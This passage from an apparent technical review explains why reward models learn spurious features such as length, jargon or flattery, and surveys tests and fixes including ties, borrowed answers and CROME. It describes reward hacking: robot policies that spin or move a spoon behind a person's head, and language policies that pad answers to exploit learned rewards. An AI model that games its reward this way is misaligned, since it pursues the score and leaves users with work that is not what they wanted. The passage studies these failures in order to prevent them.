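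Training may also end before the model has corrected its early mistakes. In one simulation, Bradley-Terry raters responded only to the causal features, which were correlated with the spurious ones. The spurious weights rose above their predicted value and then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to margins too large for their approximation. The path resembles the length example, where length gains credit early and loses it slowly.

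The same explanation may apply to their experiment with a small language model, which learned to recommend hotels from 5,000 pairs in a single pass. The irrelevant details, such as the size of the lobby, correlated at 0.99 with a hotel's real value. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time while that correlation held and 64% of the time when the experimenters reversed it. Pairs that could correct the mistake were certainly scarce, although a language model does not learn in the same steps as a linear score.

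Limits on the size of the weights can also preserve spurious credit. If the squares of the two weights in the length example can sum to at most 1, the weight on quality cannot reach 1.386. With the better answer longer in 90% of pairs, the best fit is then about 0.96 for quality and 0.27 for length. Sharing credit between correlated features gives a larger margin for the same total size, so a penalty on large weights has a similar effect. Moya and colleagues limited the weights in this way in a simulation with unbiased raters and a correlation of 0.75. When they reversed the correlation, accuracy stayed just below chance with up to 50,000 pairs. The limit could explain some of the reliance on the spurious feature, but probably not accuracy that low.

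A reward model may also be worse than the raters at recognising quality. Suppose raters still choose the better answer 80% of the time, but the model's quality signal identifies it in only 75% of pairs. The better answer is longer in 90% of pairs, and the signal's mistakes are unrelated to length. Even with unlimited data, the best weights are then 0.32 for the quality signal and 0.94 for length. Length is redundant for anyone who can see which answer is better, but for this model it is more reliable than the quality signal.

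Moya and colleagues built this condition into their experiment with a neural network. Ten causal features each contained noise as large as the variation in quality, while a shortcut feature tracked quality with much less noise. When they reversed the spurious correlations, the network chose the better answer only about 25% of the time, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

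## What trained networks and reward models do with redundant features

The length example assumed a model that could already measure length and quality and only had to weight them. A neural network must also learn to detect features in raw text or images. If one feature is easy to detect and predicts most of the labels, the network may never learn to detect another that predicts them equally well.

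### Gradient starvation

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell cats from dogs in photographs where they had made every dog brighter and every cat darker. The network classified all the altered test photographs correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. It had relied on brightness, even though the animals' shapes were still visible in the training photographs.

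They called the problem gradient starvation. The gradient is the signal that adjusts a network's weights, and it shrinks as the network's error shrinks. Once brightness predicts the labels, little error remains, so the network learns little about whiskers. They also proved a limit for a simplified network. Suppose every picture in one class has a first feature, a tenth of them also have a second, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Either feature is enough to identify the class. But when the network is 99.99% confident about pictures with only the first feature, it is at most 72% confident about a picture with only the second.

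Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues gave a more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

Here s_i is the strength of feature i in the training data, and z_j* is the network's response to feature j at the end of training. In words, strengthening feature i leaves the network with a weaker response to feature j. The paper's main theorem shows that when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the examples where they appear, strengthening the stronger one always weakens the final response to the other. The proof assumes two classes, a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights. The features are mathematical directions, which need not match properties a person would recognize, such as brightness or shape.

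This closely resembles Kamin's account of overshadowing, because whatever the learner picks up first reduces the error left for learning anything else. Kamin's rats lost little when a light overshadowed a quiet noise, because both signaled shock equally well. In the photographs, competition does harm because it keeps the network relying on the shortcut and stops it from learning about shape, which would still have worked when the brightness changed.

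Gradient starvation can also be useful, because when the quickly learned feature is the real cause, it discourages the network from learning quirks of individual examples. *Gradient Starvation* illustrates the harmful case with a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network can predict all the moves from the arrows, and then has no error left from which to learn chess. Pezeshki and colleagues see no harm in the network learning the arrows if it also learns chess.

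*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the 2020 paper did not directly show gradients shrinking during training. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measured gradients in a network that combined images with a second, dominant kind of input. When both inputs shared one error, the dominant input quickly reduced it, and the image gradient faded early. When the researchers added a separate training signal for each input, both gradients stayed substantial. This change is like replacing the Rescorla-Wagner rule with the older rules in which each cue had its own error.

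A shortcut can also persist without starvation. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a linear problem that falls outside the theorem's conditions. The model reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 40,000 passes through the data. It used the shortcut to classify the examples that fitted it and random noise to classify the rest.

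This weakens a reassuring result from the length example, in which rare pairs where the better answer was shorter eventually reduced the weight on length to zero. A model with enough capacity can memorise those pairs instead, after which they produce almost no error and stop correcting the weight.

### A penalty on the outputs

*Gradient Starvation* proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling. Developers often add a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss. Spectral decoupling replaces it with a penalty on the squared output, which for a reward model would be the margin:

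loss = −log σ(m) + (c/2) m²

The two penalties give different results in the length example when the better answer is longer in 90% of pairs. With unlimited data and c = 0.1, the best weights are as follows.

| Penalty | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0 |
| On the squared weights | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| On the squared margin | 0.90 | 0 |

A penalty on the weights again favours sharing credit between correlated features, but a penalty on the margin does not. The margin penalty still can't separate features that always occur together. If the better answer is always longer, for example, training from zero gives quality and length a weight of about 0.45 each.

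Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on coloured images of handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but the experimenters had mislabelled a quarter of the images. Colour matched the label in 80% of one set of training images and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test images.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
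| Ordinary | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The improvement is large, but the experiment does not isolate starvation. If the two training sets are the same size, colour predicts the label in 85% of training images, while perfect digit recognition would predict it in only 75%. A learner that weighted both cues ideally would follow colour whenever the two disagreed, and would score 10% on the test. So ordinary training produced a poor classifier partly because colour predicted the training labels better than the digits did.

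Spectral decoupling did not stop the network from learning about colour either. On blank coloured images, networks trained with and without it both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the misleading cue. The ordinary network's colour-based predictions were so confident that adding the digit made little difference. The researchers used the test images to choose the size of the penalty, which they warn would not be possible in general.

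In a second experiment, which is closer to the problem of a redundant feature, a network had to classify celebrities' hair as blond or dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall and 40.4% in the worst group. A modified form of spectral decoupling, with four settings to tune, lowered overall accuracy to 91.6% but raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%. A method that used group labels reached 87.8% in the worst group.

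Penalising a feature can fail because the labels still reward it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that when developers penalise the direction in which a network represents a spurious feature, the network rebuilds the feature in another direction. In a simple model, the regrowth began with the first training step. It also occurred in a sycophancy experiment, though the new component stayed smaller than the original.

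### Blocking within a prompt

*Attention as Conditioning*, by Mu Qiao, tests for blocking more directly, using standard conditioning procedures on attention layers, the parts of a language model that connect pieces of its input text. Some of these layers store associations between "keys" and "values" as they process the text, and Qiao treats the keys as cues and the values as outcomes. In the blocking test, Qiao presents cue A first and adds cue B later.

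Whether a network shows blocking depends on its rule for storing associations. Ordinary linear attention adds every pairing to its memory, whatever it already predicts, and shows no blocking. A layer called DeltaNet stores only the difference between the value and its current prediction, which is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. With a learning rate of 0.3 and eight trials of cue A alone before A and B appear together, this rule reduces the response to cue B by 94% compared with a control.

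Qiao then trained small networks on general association tasks that included no conditioning experiments. The test for blocking combined B with a cue for a different outcome. If the network had learned little about B, its output should move towards that other outcome. The blocking score was 0.259 for DeltaNet, 0.020 for linear attention and 0.006 for softmax attention, the standard kind in transformers, which keeps every earlier item available instead of compressing them into one memory.

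DeltaNet's score fell to 0.170 when Qiao made the cues more similar. Soto's argument about two sounds predicts such a decline, though some blocking remained even with the most similar cues tested.

Two kinds of error correction give different results in backward blocking, where A appears alone after the compound trials. DeltaNet's response to B stays at 0.5, as under the Rescorla-Wagner rule. A layer called MesaNet finds the least-squares fit to everything in the prompt so far, and its response to B falls from 0.5 to 0. Qiao derived this difference from the equations and did not measure it in trained language models.

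These experiments concern associations that a network forms while processing a single prompt, whereas training a reward model changes the network's weights over thousands of comparisons. A reward model built on softmax attention still learns its weights from a shared error, so the lack of blocking within a prompt does not rule it out in training. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) also reports blocking and overshadowing in a network, but that network was designed to learn from the summed expectations of its cues.

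### Accurate reward models and failed policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happens to redundant features when a network learns a reward from preferences. They used simulated robots, so they knew the true reward. For each task, they generated 324 attempts of varying quality and used the true reward to label which attempt was preferred in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained a policy to maximise the reward model's score.

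| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one, so the failure came from the reward rather than the policy search. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the reward model had given it a small positive weight. Spinning moved the joints far faster than anything in those data, so even a small weight could dominate the score.

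Speed was a redundant feature because the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the force used. When the researchers removed such features from the reward model's input, the reaching policy improved greatly. The reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons rose only slightly, which may explain why accuracy tests had not revealed the problem.

Removing irrelevant inputs did not help with the feeding task, because the model's main mistake involved a relevant input. The robot should have reduced the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Most training attempts approached from the front, where moving the spoon backward brings it closer to the mouth, so the model learned to reward backward movement. The policy then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Rewarding backward movement and rewarding a shorter distance were nearly inseparable in the training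 data, because it included few attempts where the two rules give different results.

A reward model can also rely on the wrong feature because the right one is missing from its input. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, the policy's success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model's input left out the food. The reward model learned to reward a spoon near the mouth, and the robot spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though its input also left out the food.

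Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, planted redundant features in training data. In some of their grid-world tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In attempts that go straight to the goal, calm water predicts success, though the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. With standard training, some runs learned to reward the goal and others the spurious feature. This difference suggests that the preference comparisons did not determine which feature the model learned to reward, and that chance in training did.

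### Changing one feature at a time

Language reward models have no list of inputs to remove, so researchers rewrite an answer to change one feature and see whether the score changes. But a language model asked to lengthen an answer may also make it more formal, so a change in score may not be due to length alone. *RATE* (2024) proposes rewriting twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions helps cancel out the other changes the rewriter tends to make. The resulting estimates differed significantly from those based on a single rewrite.

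In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this method to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They collected 100 pairs for each feature, with three human judgments per pair, and compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three general language models acting as judges. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For the reward models, disagreement exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness but was about 15% on lists.

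In 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, people preferred the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer used a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used jargon. We can't tell from these figures alone whether people liked lists and jargon or whether these features tended to appear in better answers.

In the rewritten pairs, where little else changed, people preferred lists even more strongly than in the training data, so the reward models' higher scores for lists largely reflect rater bias. People's preference for jargon was weaker in the rewritten pairs than in the training data, yet the reward models still scored answers with jargon higher. This is consistent with jargon being a redundant feature that gained credit from the better answers it appeared in. The comparison is indirect because different people judged the two sets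 of answers, and the rewriting may have made the jargon more conspicuous.

A high preference rate also does not show that a feature has a large weight. If a reward model added just 0.01 points for jargon and nothing else differed, it would score the version with jargon higher every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 54.4% rate in the training data would justify a bonus of about 0.18 points if the answers were otherwise equal. A model that learned exactly this bonus would choose jargon in 100% of the rewritten pairs.

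The size of the change in score is therefore more informative. *DynaCF* (2026) keeps the prompt and rejected answer fixed and neutralises the chosen answer's style without changing its content. It records how far the margin between the two answers' scores moves and whether the model now prefers the rejected answer. A change that reverses a correct choice matters more than one that breaks a tie.

*One Bias After Another* applies a similar standard to length. For each of a set of school mathematics questions, the researchers gave five reward models a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer expanded from about 171 words to 477. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or long. All five models showed a significant difference, but in different directions. An older model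 could not distinguish concise correct answers from incorrect ones, yet usually preferred the long correct version. Several newer models penalised the extra words, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to the long correct one.

The newer models were trained on data chosen to remove the preference for length, so their error looks more like overcorrection than a failure to learn that length was redundant. The same researchers added a phrase expressing uncertainty to otherwise identical answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained the phrase, and every model preferred a wrong answer without the phrase to one with it.

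Current reward models are nevertheless much better at ignoring style than those Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect small errors in content. In its easy section the right answer has the more attractive style, and in its hard section the wrong answer does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a model trained on the same dataset as Bharadwaj's four scored 87.6% on the easy section and 42.4% on the hard one. The best model in its comparison, trained on 40 million pairs, scored 97.6% and 93.5%.

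Some tests change the prompt instead of the answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the race or gender mentioned in a prompt and scored the same answer under both versions. A recent reward model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. That difference alone does not necessarily affect a policy, because it can raise the scores of all answers to the same prompt equally.

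The researchers also found that answers scored higher under the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus differs between answers to the same prompt, so it can affect a policy by rewarding answers tailored to the person's race or gender. A bonus of 0.15 would turn an even choice into a 54% preference.

Other tests start without a fixed list of suspected biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible reasons for a reward model's choices in 50 pairs. It keeps a reason as a possible bias only if the model disagreed with a human and changing the suspected feature in either direction had the expected effect. This can find biases that nobody had thought to test for, but only among the reasons the explainer generates.

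Single-feature tests measure what a finished model rewards, but usually can't show how it came to reward that feature. Comparing models trained on different data gives better evidence of this. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), reward models trained on biased data gave higher scores to answers containing the keyword "AI" in 62.6% to 96.8% of tests, compared with 12.9% to 30.3% for outside models.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) varies how reliably irrelevant features accompany the preferred answer. In one condition, one language model wrote all the preferred answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, so any habit of either model could predict the label. The other condition used several pairs of models, with the same prompts and the same difference in quality. During training, the policies' accuracy on the preferences differed by about 27% between the conditions.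 The researchers conclude that using a single pair exposes extra signals unrelated to quality. This is a kind of contingency experiment, but it changes many features at once without identifying them.

### A direct test of blocking

Nobody appears to have published a test of blocking on a reward model, or a reward-model version of Rescorla's 1968 experiment that changes the contingency while keeping the number of pairings fixed. Both would be straightforward, because experimenters can plant features in the training answers and choose the labels.

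A blocking test needs four neutral phrases, A, X, C and Y, inserted into answers of equal quality. In the first stage of training, one answer in each pair contains A, and the label favours that answer 80% of the time. In the second stage, one answer contains either A with X or C with Y, and the label again favours it 80% of the time. The experimenters then add X or Y alone to one of two otherwise identical answers and measure the difference in score. X and Y appeared equally often in training and were favoured at the same rate, so if X adds less to the score than Y, A has blocked X.

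Changing the order of the stages would show whether any protection depends on what the model learns first. A linear model trained on each stage until its weights stop changing gives these predictions.

| Training order | Margin from X | Margin from Y |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, then both combinations | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both combinations, then A alone | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Everything shuffled | 0 | 0.69 |

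If each phrase had its own error, X and Y would both reach 1.39 in all three orders. A large network could depart from all these predictions, for example by treating A and X together as a new phrase or by memorising individual pairs.

The animal experiments suggest several precautions. Experimenters should first check that the model learns about each phrase equally quickly on its own, and should swap the phrases' roles between runs. When Fixman and colleagues simulated blocking with a more noticeable added cue and an equally noticeable control, the effect appeared weaker. Y must also gain a measurable score, because otherwise blocking has nothing to reduce, as happened in the largest failed replication by Maes and colleagues. Testing a fifth phrase that never appears in training would show whether the model rewards any unusual insertion.

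A contingency test could train a reward model on each of three versions of a dataset. In every version, 1,000 pairs would have a particular phrase only in the preferred answer, and another 250, 500 or 1,000 pairs would have it only in the rejected answer. If the answers are otherwise equal, a model that fits the labels should add about 1.39, 0.69 or 0 points for the phrase, respectively. A model that only counted how often the phrase appeared in preferred answers would add the same amount in all three versions.

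The blocking design can also test the harmful kind of competition. Let A be a stock phrase the model already relies on, and X a real difference in accuracy that first appears alongside A. Let Y be an equally large difference in accuracy that first appears alongside a new phrase, C. If the model then gives X less credit than Y, its earlier reliance on the stock phrase has blocked learning about accuracy.

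## Training data and methods that separate real causes from correlates

Rescorla's rats could learn that a tone was irrelevant because they heard tones without shocks and received shocks without tones. In Wagner's relative validity experiment, the tones never came without the light, so the animals had no such evidence. A reward model can get this evidence from pairs of answers in which quality and the suspect feature do not go together.

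In the worst version of the length example, the better answer is always longer and raters choose it 80% of the time. Those pairs determine only the sum of the quality and length weights. Adding any one of the other kinds of pair in the table would determine each weight separately, giving 1.386 for quality and 0 for length.

| Kind of pair | Difference in quality | Difference in length | What the weights must satisfy |
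|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer longer | 1 | 1 | w_quality + w_length = 1.386 |
| Equally good answers | 0 | 1 | w_length = 0 |
| Equally long answers | 1 | 0 | w_quality = 1.386 |
| Better answer shorter | 1 | −1 | w_quality − w_length = 1.386 |

More data of the original kind adds no new kind of example. Changing the network or the loss doesn't either, and can only affect which solution training reaches among those that fit the data.

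### Ties

A tie is a training pair of equally good answers that differ only in features that should not matter. Developers pick the winner at random, or include the pair twice with opposite labels. This might seem to teach the model nothing, but the errors are unequal. Suppose the model scores the longer of two tied answers 1 point higher, so it expects that answer to win 73% of the time. A label that favours the longer answer raises the length weight in proportion to 0.27, and a label that favours the shorter one lowers it in proportion to 0.73. On average, each tie changes the weight on feature i by

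Δw_i = −η (σ(m) − ½) d_i

where m is the margin between the two answers and d_i is their difference in the feature. Quality does not differ, so its d is 0 and the tie leaves its weight alone. If the model is already indifferent, m is 0 and no weight changes on average.

In the length example, any share of ties eventually brings the length weight to zero, and ordinary pairs then raise the quality weight to 1.386. A larger share makes this happen sooner. With the same learning rate as before, the length weight after 5,000 pairs is 0.69 if there are no ties, about 0.38 if a tenth of the pairs are ties, and about 0.14 if three tenths are.

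Ties can therefore separate features that ordinary pairs cannot, but they only partly reduce rater bias. In the earlier example, rater bias gave length a weight of 0.5. If ties make up 30% of the data, the best compromise is a length weight of about 0.3, because the ordinary pairs still reflect the bias.

Moya and colleagues prove a more general result for small margins. If irrelevant features vary equally in every direction, ties reduce the total weight on them to at most

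s / (s + tv)

of its former size. Here s is the share of ordinary pairs, t is the share of ties, and v is the average squared difference in irrelevant features among ties, divided by the same average among ordinary pairs. With 30% ties and a v of 5, the weight falls to about a third. Ties with a large contrast thus do more than ties between nearly identical answers.

*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* reports a hotel experiment that supports this. The experiment added ties between hotels of nearly equal value to the training data, with either a large or a small contrast in irrelevant details such as lobby size. The table shows how often the language model then chose the better hotel.

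| Correlation between irrelevant details and value | No ties | Low-contrast ties | High-contrast ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Removed | 74% | 82% | 83% |
| Reversed | 64% | 77% | 87% |

Training with ties used more pairs in total, but both kinds of tie added the same number, so quantity alone does not explain why high-contrast ties worked better. The share of ties is 30% in the blog post, whereas the paper's notation implies 70%. In the experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data. The benefit appeared only in larger datasets because errors from limited data hid it when there were few pairs.

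### Choosing which ties to use

A model learns nothing from a tie with no margin, so developers can save effort by finding the ties on which it is most wrong. *Selective Tie Learning* first trains a model on ordinary pairs, then measures its margin on every tie in a pool and keeps those with the largest margins in either direction. By the formula above, a tie with a margin of 3 produces a gradient about 18 times as large as an otherwise similar tie with a margin of 0.1.

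The researchers tested this on hotels and on a task with planted emojis. In the emoji task, the safer of two answers always won, and during training it usually had more emojis. To make a tie, they paired the safer answer with a copy that had no emojis. They trained with 500 ties and then reversed the correlations.

| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with large margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
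| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

For hotels, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. A few ties can increase a model's overall reliance on irrelevant features. This can happen when the two answers differ in several such features, because reducing the margin between them may mean giving more weight to one that varies more in ordinary data. In a simulation with a linear model, the researchers' formula correctly predicted whether a tie would help or harm in 99.8% of cases.

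Developers can also construct pairs in which the better answer has less of the suspect feature, as in the last row of the first table. According to the blog post, each such pair can reduce a spurious weight faster than a tie, but developers have to be able to name and measure the feature. Too many of these pairs will make the model penalise the feature, as some newer reward models penalise length, whereas ties stop having an effect once the model scores the tied answers equally.

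Yamamoto and Kawahara use ties in a third way. They reverse the label on pairs where the model's attempt was as accurate as the reference answer, and weight each reversed pair by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. If p is one third, each reversed tie counts half as much as an ordinary pair, and the average difference in style between winners and losers is zero at the start of training. This removes mean bias but not leakage, so the method depends on limiting how far training goes.

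### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Collecting ties requires someone to judge that two answers are equally good. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid that judgment by using answers written for other prompts. For each prompt, they take its own two answers and four answers to two other prompts. They label each on-topic answer as better than each off-topic answer, which gives eight new comparisons. They label any two off-topic answers as a tie, which gives six more.

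An answer moved to another prompt is off-topic, so it loses the comparison even if it is long, uses a lot of bold type or opens with a stock phrase. This separates relevance from any feature that belongs to the answer alone, including features nobody has thought of. The method can't separate relevance from a feature that depends on the prompt, such as agreement with an opinion the user has just expressed, because that feature disappears when the answer is moved.

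Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs. The chosen answer was longer in about 60% of them. The dataset's compilers had deleted pairs with similar scores as probably mislabelled, which also removed likely ties. Liu and colleagues generated new comparisons, tested a random half of them on an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This brought the total to 2.4 million pairs.

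They tested the resulting reward model on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. They also used it to select a language model's answers or train on them, and compared these answers with GPT-4's. The win rates in the table are statistically corrected for answer length.

| | Ordinary reward model | With borrowed answers |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
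| RewardBench, difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Win rate, best of 64 answers | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| Win rate, policy trained with DPO | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Average length, policy trained with DPO | 2,416 characters | 1,723 characters |

The ties contributed little to these gains. Without them, the trained policy's win rate was 51.7% and its answers were just as short. This fits the length example. If on-topic answers win whether they are longer or shorter, those comparisons already push the length weight to zero, leaving ties little to correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence that breaking correlations helps, but weak evidence that ties do.

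Reasoning accuracy may have fallen because of the new comparisons. They always rank an on-topic answer with a mistake above an off-topic answer without one, so they train the reward model to favor relevance but not correctness. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that such artifacts matter less in mathematics and code.

### Changing one quality at a time

Rewriting an answer can provide the comparison that borrowed answers lack. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes CROME, a four-step method.

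1. A language model lists the qualities that should decide between answers to a question, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities, changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred answer.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to unrelated questions and label them as ties.
4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and train on these together with the original data.

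The third step deals with side effects of the second. For example, a rewrite might make an answer clearer but also longer. Under the original question, the longer version is labelled better, which raises the combined weight on clarity and length. Under an unrelated question, neither version is useful, so they are labelled a tie, which pushes the weight on length towards zero. Training on both labels therefore puts the weight on clarity, provided that clarity really has no value when an answer is off topic.

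The table gives RewardBench accuracy for Bradley-Terry reward models built on the same nine-billion-parameter language model.

| | Ordinary | Borrowed answers (RRM) | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |

Most of CROME's advantage over the borrowed-answer method is in safety. This fits CROME's design, because a refusal and a harmful reply can both be on topic, so a model can learn which should win only from comparisons that change harmfulness itself. A version of CROME that compares two answers directly also beat the borrowed-answer method on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's text without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code.

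The rewrites came from a much larger language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so CROME might simply pass on that model's judgments. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by repeating the work with the smaller Gemma-3-27B. CROME kept a smaller advantage, with an average accuracy of 67.9% on reWordBench, compared with 64.7% for borrowed answers and 60.0% for ordinary training.

In principle, CROME can address redundant and inseparable features without anyone having to name them. It can also reduce rater bias, because the new labels come from a list of qualities rather than from the raters. But the list may have its own biases, and the original labels remain in the data.

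### Splitting the model's internal state

Some methods leave the comparisons unchanged and alter how the network uses them. Spectral decoupling, the penalty on large margins, is one example. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* instead splits the internal state from which a reward model calculates its score. An encoder turns that state into two parts, which the researchers call causal and non-causal. Training then pursues four aims at once:

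- The score depends only on the causal part, which must predict the raters' choices.
- A penalty limits how much information the causal part carries.
- A decoder must be able to rebuild the original state from both parts together, so the network can't simply discard what it doesn't need.
- A second scoring layer tries to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal part, while the encoder learns to make it fail.

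The two parts are named for what the researchers hope they will contain, but nothing in the training identifies length as non-causal. If length predicts the raters' choices, leaving it in the non-causal part helps the second scoring layer, so training pushes the encoder to move it into the part that sets the score. The limit on information pushes the other way and may exclude a redundant feature, but it doesn't separate the real cause from a feature that always occurs with it.

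The results are still good. In the experiment with a planted sycophantic phrase, accuracy on the altered test data fell by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary reward model. On mathematical problems, the average score hardly varied with length. In a more demanding test, the researchers also trained policies against each reward model and checked the policies' final answers to mathematical problems.

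| Method | Reward model's accuracy on pairs | Policy's accuracy on problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 66.9% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| Split internal state | 70.1% | 74.0% |

GoalRM trains the network's internal state to distinguish good answers from bad. InfoRM limits the information in that state without splitting it. The policies trained with InfoRM and with the split state both optimised a filtered score, but one became much worse than the starting model and the other much better.

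### Recovering the prompt from the answer

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure whether an answer addresses its prompt by trying to reconstruct the prompt from the answer. They collect four answers to each of 20,000 prompts, from several sources. A pretrained network converts each answer into a short list of active features, and a decoder learns to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from that list. The four answers share a subject but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to use the subject. Its prediction error, s, is low when an answer is on topic.

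The reward model then trains on a modified loss, where r is its score and the subscripts mark the chosen and rejected answers:

loss = −log σ((r_chosen − r_rejected) + k(s_chosen − s_rejected))

With enough data and flexibility, the learned score equals the ordinary score minus k times s, a penalty for drifting off topic. The method leaves the rest of the score unchanged, including any credit for length, but the penalty can offset that credit. The decoder's error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases, so padding an answer usually increases the penalty.

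In a test with rewritten answers, an ordinary reward model favoured one length over the other in about three quarters of pairs with the same content. With the penalty, the split was close to even. The penalised model also preferred an on-topic answer to one that drifted off topic, in 64.2% of pairs, up from 50%. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for the borrowed-answer method on the same data. Selecting the best of eight answers with the penalised model raised the length-corrected win rate only from 48.3% to 49.9%.

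The decoder did no better than chance at separating chosen answers from rejected ones, scoring 48.7%. Lu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the decoder adds information the labels lack, but it also means that relevance rarely decided between the answers in those pairs. They acknowledge that a false answer can be on topic. A refusal of a harmful request can look off topic, and safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.2% even though they switched off the penalty for the most extreme pairs.

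### Comparisons collected after the policy has changed

The methods so far depend on predicting how correlations might break, but optimising a policy breaks them without anyone having to predict how. Raters who compare the policy's padded answers with shorter ones supply evidence that may have been rare in the original data. In the reaching task studied by Tien and colleagues, a single comparison between a spinning robot and one that moved towards the target would have provided evidence absent from more than 50,000 earlier pairs.

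Raters can judge only a fraction of the possible pairs of attempts, so developers must choose which pairs to show them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses one selection method as a baseline. Researchers train several reward models from different random starting points. In each round, they collect up to 200 attempts by the current policy, add attempts by a trusted reference policy, and form every possible pair. They then ask for preferences on the pairs where the reward models' predictions differ most.

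In the length example, if the better answer is always longer and the answers differ equally in length and quality, training changes both weights by the same amount, so a model that starts with slightly more weight on length than on quality keeps that difference. After training, all the models agree on ordinary pairs but disagree on a pair in which the longer answer is worse. The procedure would therefore send a rater the pair that separates the two features.

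Models built on the same pretrained network can also share a mistake, and then comparing their scores will not reveal it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) notes that averaging or otherwise combining several reward models can slow the exploitation of their errors but does not prevent it. The paper's method searches for answers that expose a reward model's errors and trains the model on them. This made the reward models harder to exploit and improved the policies trained against them.

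Other researchers update the reward model continuously without collecting new human ratings. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the policy produces a group of answers to each prompt at every training step, and the reward model learns from these answers before scoring them. This keeps the reward model trained on the kind of answers the policy currently writes. But without new human judgments, the updates add no direct evidence about whether people care about a feature that has only just become common.

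New comparisons can help a reward model distinguish real causes from features that were coincidental, redundant or inseparable in the earlier data, provided the policy produces answers in which the causes and those features vary separately. They can't remove rater bias, so if raters like padding, asking them to compare more padded answers will reinforce the reward for padding.

### Rewrites that change more than intended

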